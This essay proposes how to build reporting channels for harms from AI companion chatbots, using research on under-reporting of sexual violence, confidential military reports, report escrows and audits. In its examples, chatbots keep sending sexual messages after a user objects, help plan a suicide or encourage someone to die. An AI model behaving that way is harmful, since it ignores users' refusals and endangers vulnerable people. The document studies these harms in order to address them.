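A controlling partner might open a woman's companion app, read her sexual conversations and threaten to show them to her family. She may live with him, depend on his income and be in danger if he learns she has told anyone. The chatbot is not at fault here, and the company may not be either. A complaints office that filed the case as a privacy fault would miss the danger she is in. If he hit her after finding the chats, the police might make the opposite mistake and record domestic violence without mentioning the chatbot.

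**A bot of a real person.** On Character.AI, according to the order in *Garcia*, a user creates a character by entering details such as a name and description, and can share it or keep it private. A man could use this to make a sexual imitation of a former partner without her consent. He acts intentionally, and she has reason to fear him. But she may be unable to identify him without the company's records, and if he keeps the character private, she may never learn that it exists.

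She may also never have used a chatbot. The six survey questions suggested earlier would miss her, because they are for people who have used one in the past six months. To include her, a survey would have to ask everyone in the sample whether somebody had made a chatbot that imitated them.

The research on violence applies directly in both examples, so anyone sorting complaints should find out early whether another person is involved. Advice that suits a faulty product, such as saving the transcript and writing to the company, could endanger someone whose partner reads her messages.

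A character that a stranger wrote for general use is harder to classify. Its author may have made it sexually aggressive without any particular victim in mind, and a child may find it. Garcia's complaint alleges that even custom characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data. If so, the author bears some of the blame, but the company could still have prevented the harm.

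### Does the comparison trivialise violence?

People who have survived rape may reasonably object to seeing it discussed alongside a clingy message from an app. Rape violates a person's body and a violent partner can kill, whereas a user who dislikes a message can close the window. Another worry is that if any unwelcome output counts as abuse, police, courts and funders will find the word less useful for identifying who needs help.

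Garcia took nearly the opposite view when she told the Senate subcommittee that the sexual messages her son received were "sexual abuse" and that an adult who had sent them to a child would be in prison. Her son was 14 and the messages were explicit, whereas the objection is most persuasive for an adult who finds a chatbot's flirting annoying. Chatbot harms vary too much in severity for one ranking to cover them all.

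The main reply to the objection is that comparing how people report two harms doesn't require the harms to be equally bad. Drug researchers study the under-reporting of mild reactions, such as rashes, together with that of life-threatening ones, such as organ failure, without implying that they are equally serious. The research on violence offers methods and possible causes of under-reporting, each of which may turn out not to apply to chatbots.

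That reply doesn't fully answer the worry about language, which also has practical consequences for chatbot users. In the research on rape, one of the most common barriers to reporting was that victims minimised what had happened. If a complaint form likened chatbot harms to sexual assault, a user whose companion had only kept flirting might decide that her experience was too minor to mention. So designers should use the comparison when planning surveys and complaint systems, but the forms themselves should only describe acts. Published counts should also keep chatbot harms separate from violence by people.

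Using only the drug comparison would avoid causing offence. But designers who modelled a reporting system on drug reports would have little reason to ask whether a user's partner knows about the chatbot, or whether the user wants to keep the companion that harmed her.

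## Setting up a channel that people will use

Anyone who sets up a reporting channel for chatbot harms has to decide who receives reports, whether people give their names, what the form asks, what evidence to accept, what happens after a report, and what to publish. Police forces, armies and universities have faced most of these decisions in handling reports of sexual violence. Some of their reforms led more people to report, while others only changed which office people went to or how many complaints officers recorded.

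### What exists for chatbots now

Americans can report a chatbot to the company that runs it or to a government office. Many apps let users rate or flag a reply in seconds, but the flag goes only to the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, takes complaints about almost any business, and Gizmodo reported in August 2025 on ChatGPT users who had filed complaints about their mental health. The FTC looks for patterns in complaints but doesn't resolve individual cases, so it is little help to someone who just wants a chatbot to stop sending sexual messages.

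In September 2025 the FTC also opened an inquiry into AI companions. According to JCOTS, the agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and SpaceXAI, asking what they had done to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions and to limit the effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry gathers information from companies, not from users.

California's SB 243, which became law in 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. As passed, it also requires them to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, including how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number measures how often the chatbot detected a crisis, so a conversation in which it failed to detect the danger and helped someone plan a suicide would not be counted.

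In 2026, legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills, and 16 had become law by the end of July. JCOTS found that most proposals shared the same basic provisions, including requiring companies to report on safety and adverse incidents and having the state's attorney general enforce the rules. Those shared provisions did not include a way for users to report harm. JCOTS recommends that Virginia require one and make companies submit an annual report on the complaints they receive.

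| Channel or rule | Lets users report? | Makes companies report? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or flag button | Yes, to the company | No |
| Complaint to the FTC | Yes | No |
| FTC inquiry, 2025 | No | Yes, the companies it chose |
| California's SB 243 | No | Yes, every year |
| Typical state bill, 2026 | No | Yes |
| JCOTS's proposal for Virginia | Yes | Yes |

### Who receives the report

The company has the logs and can fix a fault fastest. But some users who complained to developers were disbelieved or got no reply, so people should also be able to go to an independent body without telling the company first. That body could be a new specialist office or a desk inside an existing one. India has tried both for reports of violence against women.

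*Gender, Crime and Punishment* (Amaral, Bhalotra and Prakash, 2021) found that police reports of crimes against women rose by 29% when Indian cities opened women's police stations. The increase came mainly from reports of domestic violence and seemed to reflect more reporting, not more violence. But *Gender, Law Enforcement, and Access to Justice* (Jassal, 2020) found no increase in registered crime in Haryana. Ordinary stations there used the new ones as a reason to pass cases on, so victims had to travel further. The women's stations also tended to encourage victims to reconcile with their abusers instead of arresting anyone. The two studies cover different places and use different data, so both may be right.

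*Policing in patriarchy*, by Sukhtankar, Kruks-Wisner and Mangla, reports a randomised trial of women's help desks inside ordinary police stations in Madhya Pradesh. Working with the researchers, the police set up desks at 120 stations chosen at random, while another 60 stations carried on as before. Each desk had a private space and trained officers, and at 59 of the stations a female officer was supposed to run it. Over 11 months, the stations with desks registered 14.1% more criminal cases of crimes against women, though the evidence for this overall effect is fairly weak (p = 0.08). The whole increase came from the stations where women were assigned to run the desks, which registered 26.4% more cases.

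Surveys of residents and video of station entrances showed no sign that more women were going to the police, although some of the video was missing. But officers had become more likely to register a case when a woman brought one. The desks raised the last of the four probabilities that determine the recorded share and left the others roughly unchanged.

*Women's Police Stations and Intimate Partner Violence* (Perova and Reynolds, 2017) found no strong association on average between women's police stations in Brazil and the killing of women, but the rate was about 17% lower in metropolitan areas that opened one. A lower death rate may matter more than an increase in reporting, but it doesn't show whether more women reported violence.

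Haryana's experience suggests that if a state opened a specialist office for chatbot harms, the police and the companies might send everyone there and stop taking complaints themselves. They should have to record and forward each complaint, so that a user who goes to the wrong place doesn't have to start again.

### Whether the reporter gives a name

In the US armed forces, victims of sexual assault can choose between two kinds of report. An unrestricted report goes to criminal investigators, and the victim's commander learns of it. A restricted report gives the victim confidential access to care and an advocate without starting an investigation or notifying the commander. There is clearly demand for a confidential option, since only 41% of active-duty women would trust the military system to protect their privacy after an assault, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual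 Assault in the Military* (2026).

Victims made 1,995 restricted reports in 2016 and 3,574 in 2025, a rise of 79%, according to the Department of War's *Statistical Data on Sexual Assault*. Unrestricted reports rose by only 9%, from 4,591 to 5,022. Reports that stayed confidential accounted for about three quarters of the total growth.

Some of these people might have made an unrestricted report if they'd had no other choice. Since 2021, unrestricted reports have fallen by 21%, while reports that stay confidential have risen by 19%. But the confidential option existed throughout the decade, so the figures can't show what effect introducing it had. A confidential report can still lead to an investigation, because the victim can convert it to an unrestricted one at any time. In 2025, 598 people did so, and their reports made up 12% of that year's unrestricted reports.

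**Mandatory reporting.** Some rules require anyone who hears of an assault to tell the authorities. Such a rule would end the military's confidential "restricted" reports. If none of the 3,574 people who started with a restricted report in 2025 had come forward, the military would have received 45% fewer reports. The actual drop would be smaller because some of them would have reported openly, but the figures don't show how many.

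A similar rule for chatbots might require companies to alert the police or a parent whenever a user mentions suicide. The respondent in Elon University's survey who vented suicidal feelings to AI because nobody would act on them would probably stop if such a rule existed. An immediate danger to life can justify breaking confidentiality, but the form should state the exceptions before anyone starts typing. Lawmakers can also require companies to send every complaint to a regulator without the complainant's name.

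An **information escrow** holds a report sealed until some condition is met, such as a second report about the same person. Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs one for sexual assault. When two or more survivors name the same offender, its encrypted system registers a match and a confidential advocate contacts them to discuss their options. Anyone with a US college email address can use it, and people in 49 states have created accounts, according to Callisto's *Our Impact*. Callisto also reports that 90% of users felt more secure knowing about it, but this doesn't show that more of them reported. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* rates the evidence for the programme as "Emerging".

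The US military has a similar programme called CATCH, in which victims submit details of a suspect anonymously. It received 3,571 entries between August 2019 and September 2025 and produced 203 matches, or about six for every 100 entries. Since an entry can also match an open investigation, matches between two victims may be rarer. The programme can identify repeat offenders whose offences nobody would otherwise have linked, but most people who submit an entry will not hear of a match.

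An escrow should find matches more easily when a product is at fault than when a person is. Suppose a man assaults three people and each has a 10% chance of making an entry. The chance that at least two do is 2.8%. If a chatbot fault affects 5,000 users and each has a 0.1% chance of making an entry, the chance of at least two entries is 96%.

But while the reports stay sealed, the fault keeps harming people. It would be better to seal only the name and the transcript, and to give investigators the date, the software version and the type of harm immediately.

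### What the form asks and what evidence it takes

An empty text box is a bad way to start a report form. Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, cite earlier research in which volunteers who tried to report non-consensual pornography got stuck when faced with a blank page. Falduti and Radu built a chatbot that asks victims of image-based abuse short questions, one at a time, about where they are, where and when the abuse happened, when they discovered it and what happened. It also asks for a link to the images. It then drafts a formal report from the answers, with blanks for personal details. The victim fills these in before sending the report to the police or a platform.

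Three legal and police experts tried the tool, and all strongly agreed that it collected enough information to start a case. No victims tested it, so nobody knows whether it would lead more of them to report. In the published example, the tool made a mistake in the space for the location of the incident, writing that it was unknown but "assumed to involve the ex-partner". A victim in distress could easily miss such an error, and a defence lawyer might later use it against her.

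For reporting chatbot harms, a plain form with a list of acts to tick is probably safer than a chatbot. Someone a chatbot has just harmed may not want to confide in another one. If a channel uses AI to draft reports, it should keep the person's own words beside the draft.

The form should ask only what happened and when, whether another person is involved, whether it is safe to reply, and what the user wants, including whether they want to keep the companion. Parents, bereaved relatives and people imitated by someone else's chatbot need a version that doesn't require an account.

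The software can supply most of the evidence, including the time, app version, model version and settings, which users are unlikely to remember. The transcript should be optional at first, because requiring it will turn away people who would have described the problem in a sentence. But the company should save a copy on the day of the report, in case the user deletes the companion.

### What happens after someone reports

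In the 2025 military survey, the three most common reasons service members gave for not reporting were that they believed nothing would be done, thought the incident wasn't serious enough, and worried about a backlash from colleagues. A quick reply from a person can help counter the belief that nothing will be done, if action follows.

Victims may also have broken rules themselves, for instance by drinking underage. The Department of War calls fear of punishment for such misconduct one of the most significant barriers to reporting. Under its "Safe to Report" policy, officials have to decide whether the victim's offence was minor, and prosecutors can't take a minor offence to a court-martial. The policy's effect on reporting is hard to isolate because the armed forces changed other things in the same period, such as who prosecutes sexual assault.

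Chatbot companies could similarly promise that users who report an abusive conversation will not lose their accounts over minor violations in the transcript. They would still need exceptions for serious violations, such as sexual material involving children, and should list those exceptions in advance.

A company that keeps the account open should still block dangerous replies from the chatbot. If the chatbot has been encouraging someone to die, the company should do this immediately, and a person should offer help. The company can usually take these steps without erasing the companion's memory.

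### What to publish

If companies report on themselves, somebody has to check the figures, as campus crime statistics in the United States show. Federal law requires more than 11,000 schools to submit these statistics, and the Department of Education sometimes audits the schools. Corey Rayburn Yung of the University of Kansas studied 269 large institutions, 31 of which the department had audited. During the audits, those universities' figures for sexual assault rose by nearly 44%, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *KU professor’s research suggests on-campus sex assault vastly underreported*. Afterwards they fell back to about their earlier level. The figures for robbery, burglary and aggravated assault showed no such change.

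If assaults came to the universities' attention at the same rate during audits as at other times, the universities normally left out about 31% of the assaults they would have counted under audit (1 − 1/1.44 ≈ 0.31). An audit, or the scandal that led to it, may instead have encouraged more students to report, though that would not easily explain why the numbers fell back so soon after the auditors left.

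Universities that the department had fined later behaved like universities it had not fined, Yung told the American Psychological Association (2015). He recommended larger fines, probation and more frequent audits.

A regulator should compare a sample of the company's raw complaints with its published count. The published figures should include the number of complaints, the number of users, the types of harm, how long the company took to reply and what it changed. If only two people reported a harm, the regulator can count it under a broader category so that nobody can identify them.

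### One report from first click to regulator

Maya has used a companion app for a year, and her husband doesn't know. In March her companion, Theo, starts sending sexual messages and continues after she tells it to stop. (Maya, the app and the reporting service are invented.)

1. **She opens the form.** Maya holds her finger on one of the messages and picks "Report". The first screen explains that her account and Theo will stay as they are, that a person will read the report and that nobody will email her. She chooses to send it to an independent reporting service without her name.

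2. **She answers five questions.** From a list of acts, she ticks "It sent sexual messages after I told it to stop". She gives the date and adds that she has slept badly since. She isn't afraid of anyone who might learn about the report. If she were, the service would ask how to contact her safely before doing anything else. She wants the messages to stop, and she wants to keep Theo.

3. **She chooses the evidence.** The app offers the last 20 messages. Maya removes 12 about her mother's illness and sends the other eight. Each carries a digital signature, a code that lets the service check that the text came from the company and that nobody has altered it. The app adds its version, 5.2, and the model version.

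4. **The service redacts the transcript.** It keeps the eight original messages sealed and makes a copy with black bars over Maya's name, Theo's name and her town. A reader can still see that she objected at 9.14 p.m. and that two more sexual messages followed.

5. **She gets a reply.** Maya has a case number and a password for a web page, so nothing appears on the tablet she shares with her husband. Two days later a caseworker writes that the signature is valid and explains who will see the redacted copy.

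6. **The company responds.** It receives the redacted copy and a request to test version 5.2. It has agreed not to try to identify Maya, though it could probably do so by searching its logs. It supplies a setting that blocks sexual messages without changing Theo's memory or personality, and the caseworker tells Maya how to turn it on.

7. **The regulator receives the case.** At the end of the month, the service finds 11 similar reports about version 5.2 and sends all 12 to the regulator without names. The regulator asks the company for its test results and a date for a permanent fix. In May the caseworker asks Maya whether the messages have stopped and whether reporting has caused her any trouble.

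Step 6 is the weak point because the company's promise not to identify Maya is hard to enforce. The service could hold back the exact times and wording until several users have reported the same fault, which would make her harder to identify but slow down the fix.

### Matching reports by version

Twelve reports about one version don't prove that the version is at fault, since it may simply have more users. The service can compare the share of complaints that concern this problem:

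ratio = (complaints about the problem ÷ all complaints, for this version) ÷ (the same share for other versions)

Suppose version 5.2 drew 80 complaints of every sort, of which 12 were about sexual messages that continued after an objection. All other versions together drew 300, of which nine were about this. The ratio is

(12 ÷ 80) ÷ (9 ÷ 300) = 15% ÷ 3% = 5

The 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 11.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug regulators use the same ratio to spot medicines with unusually many reports of a particular reaction.

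Because the formula compares shares, it still works if users of version 5.2 complain more about everything. It can mislead if they complain more about this one problem, perhaps because someone on a forum urged them to. Testers can find out whether version 5.2 is worse by running the same conversations on both versions. If the chatbot ignores an objection in 40 of 200 conversations on version 5.2 and in 4 of 200 on version 5.1, the problem is more common on version 5.2, whatever prompted the complaints.

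A company can replace the model on its servers without updating the app, so the app version may not be enough. The form should also record the model version and the time. The service should match reports by what the chatbot did, not by the companion's name.

### False and duplicate reports

Some reports will be mistaken and a few will be malicious. In less than 1% of the US military's sexual assault cases against accused people in 2025, investigators found evidence that the alleged assault had not happened. The rate of false reports may be higher, because some of the many cases without enough evidence may also have been false. But the figure doesn't support the idea that confidential reporting fills a system with false reports.

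Chatbot complaints are easier to check than reports of sexual violence, because the service can verify that a signed transcript is genuine. The transcript can still leave out the part where the user asked for the harmful message. The service should label each report as confirmed, unconfirmed or contradicted by the log, and publish the number of each. It should keep unconfirmed reports, since ten about the same version of a chatbot may be reason to test that version. It also shouldn't penalise people who turn out to be mistaken, or others will wait until they are certain before reporting.

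Duplicate reports are more common than lies in the incident databases, and a complaints service will get duplicates too. Maya might also complain to the FTC and write a review. The service can give her a case number to quote elsewhere, and can use the code on each signed message to recognise the same conversation without knowing her name. It should link the duplicates and count reports, people and incidents separately.

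Removing duplicates can change the result. If three of the 12 reports about version 5.2 were copies, the count would fall to nine out of 77 complaints and the ratio from 5 to 3.9, which is still high enough to justify a test.

### When more reports mean more trust

The number of reports is the number of harms multiplied by the share that people report, so it can rise because either one does. The military figures show how misleading the number can be without a survey beside it:

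| Year | Estimated victims | Reports | Reports per 100 estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20 |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25 |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33 |

Between 2021 and 2023, reports hardly changed while the estimated number of victims fell by almost a fifth. Over the next two years, reports fell by 6% but the number of victims fell much faster, so the share who reported seems to have gone up, even though the drop in reports could look like a loss of trust.

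The last column is only an approximation, because the surveys ask about the past year, whereas the reports include assaults from earlier in a person's service. If more victims of older assaults come forward, the rate rises even if no more of the past year's victims have reported.

**Reporting after #MeToo.** The #MeToo movement spread in October 2017, when people began sharing experiences of sexual harassment and assault on social media. In *The Effects of Social Movements*, Levy and Mattsson (2024) used police data from 31 mostly wealthy countries to estimate its effect on reporting. They compared sex crimes with other crimes, before and after the movement began, in countries where it was strong and where it was weak, so a change in policing that affected all crimes equally would not distort the result. The movement increased the number of sex crimes reported to the police by 10% in its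 first six months.

They also had evidence that the increase came from more reporting. Records from eight large US cities give the dates of both the crime and the report. Reports of crimes committed before the movement rose especially strongly, and the movement can't have changed how many of those crimes took place. In a survey of American university students, the reporting rate rose while the number of assaults fell.

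*Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, which also used police records from large US cities, found that reporting had been rising for years before October 2017. It too found that #MeToo added to the rise, but the movement accounts for only part of the increase.

Levy and Mattsson think the effect most likely occurred because people came to see sexual misconduct as more serious. They found no evidence that stigma decreased or that victims expected a better response from the authorities. So publicity may prompt reports from chatbot users who think their experience is too minor, even if it does nothing for those who are ashamed or distrustful. The gain may also be small. In eight countries with data, victims reported about 15% of sexual assaults to the police, and a 10% increase would bring that to 16.5%.

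The same test works for a chatbot channel that records both when each harm happened and when the person reported it. Suppose a publicity campaign starts in June and reports of harms from before June double. The campaign has made people more willing to report, or helped them recognise what happened. If only reports of new harms increase, and they all concern an update released in June, the product is a more likely cause than the campaign. The people running the channel can check either conclusion with a regular survey of users.

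### Signs that a channel is failing

A low count tells the people running a channel very little, since it could mean few harms or little trust. Some other figures are more informative:

- Many people open the form and leave at the same page. If that page asks for the transcript, the request is probably putting them off.
- Complaints about billing keep coming, but almost nobody reports sexual messages or dependence, although a survey finds plenty of both.
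- Users who report lose their accounts more often than similar users who don't.
- The company's count jumps whenever an outsider audits it.
- People who have reported once don't come back when they have another problem.
- Nearly all reports come from adults who write in English, although the app has many other users.

The share of restricted (confidential) military reports that victims later opened to investigators fell from 23% in 2019 to 17% in 2025. Victims may have lost faith in investigations, or the confidential option may have begun to reach people who never wanted an investigation. The best way to find out is to ask a sample of those who kept their reports confidential. A chatbot service could do this through the private page it uses to reply to people who file reports.
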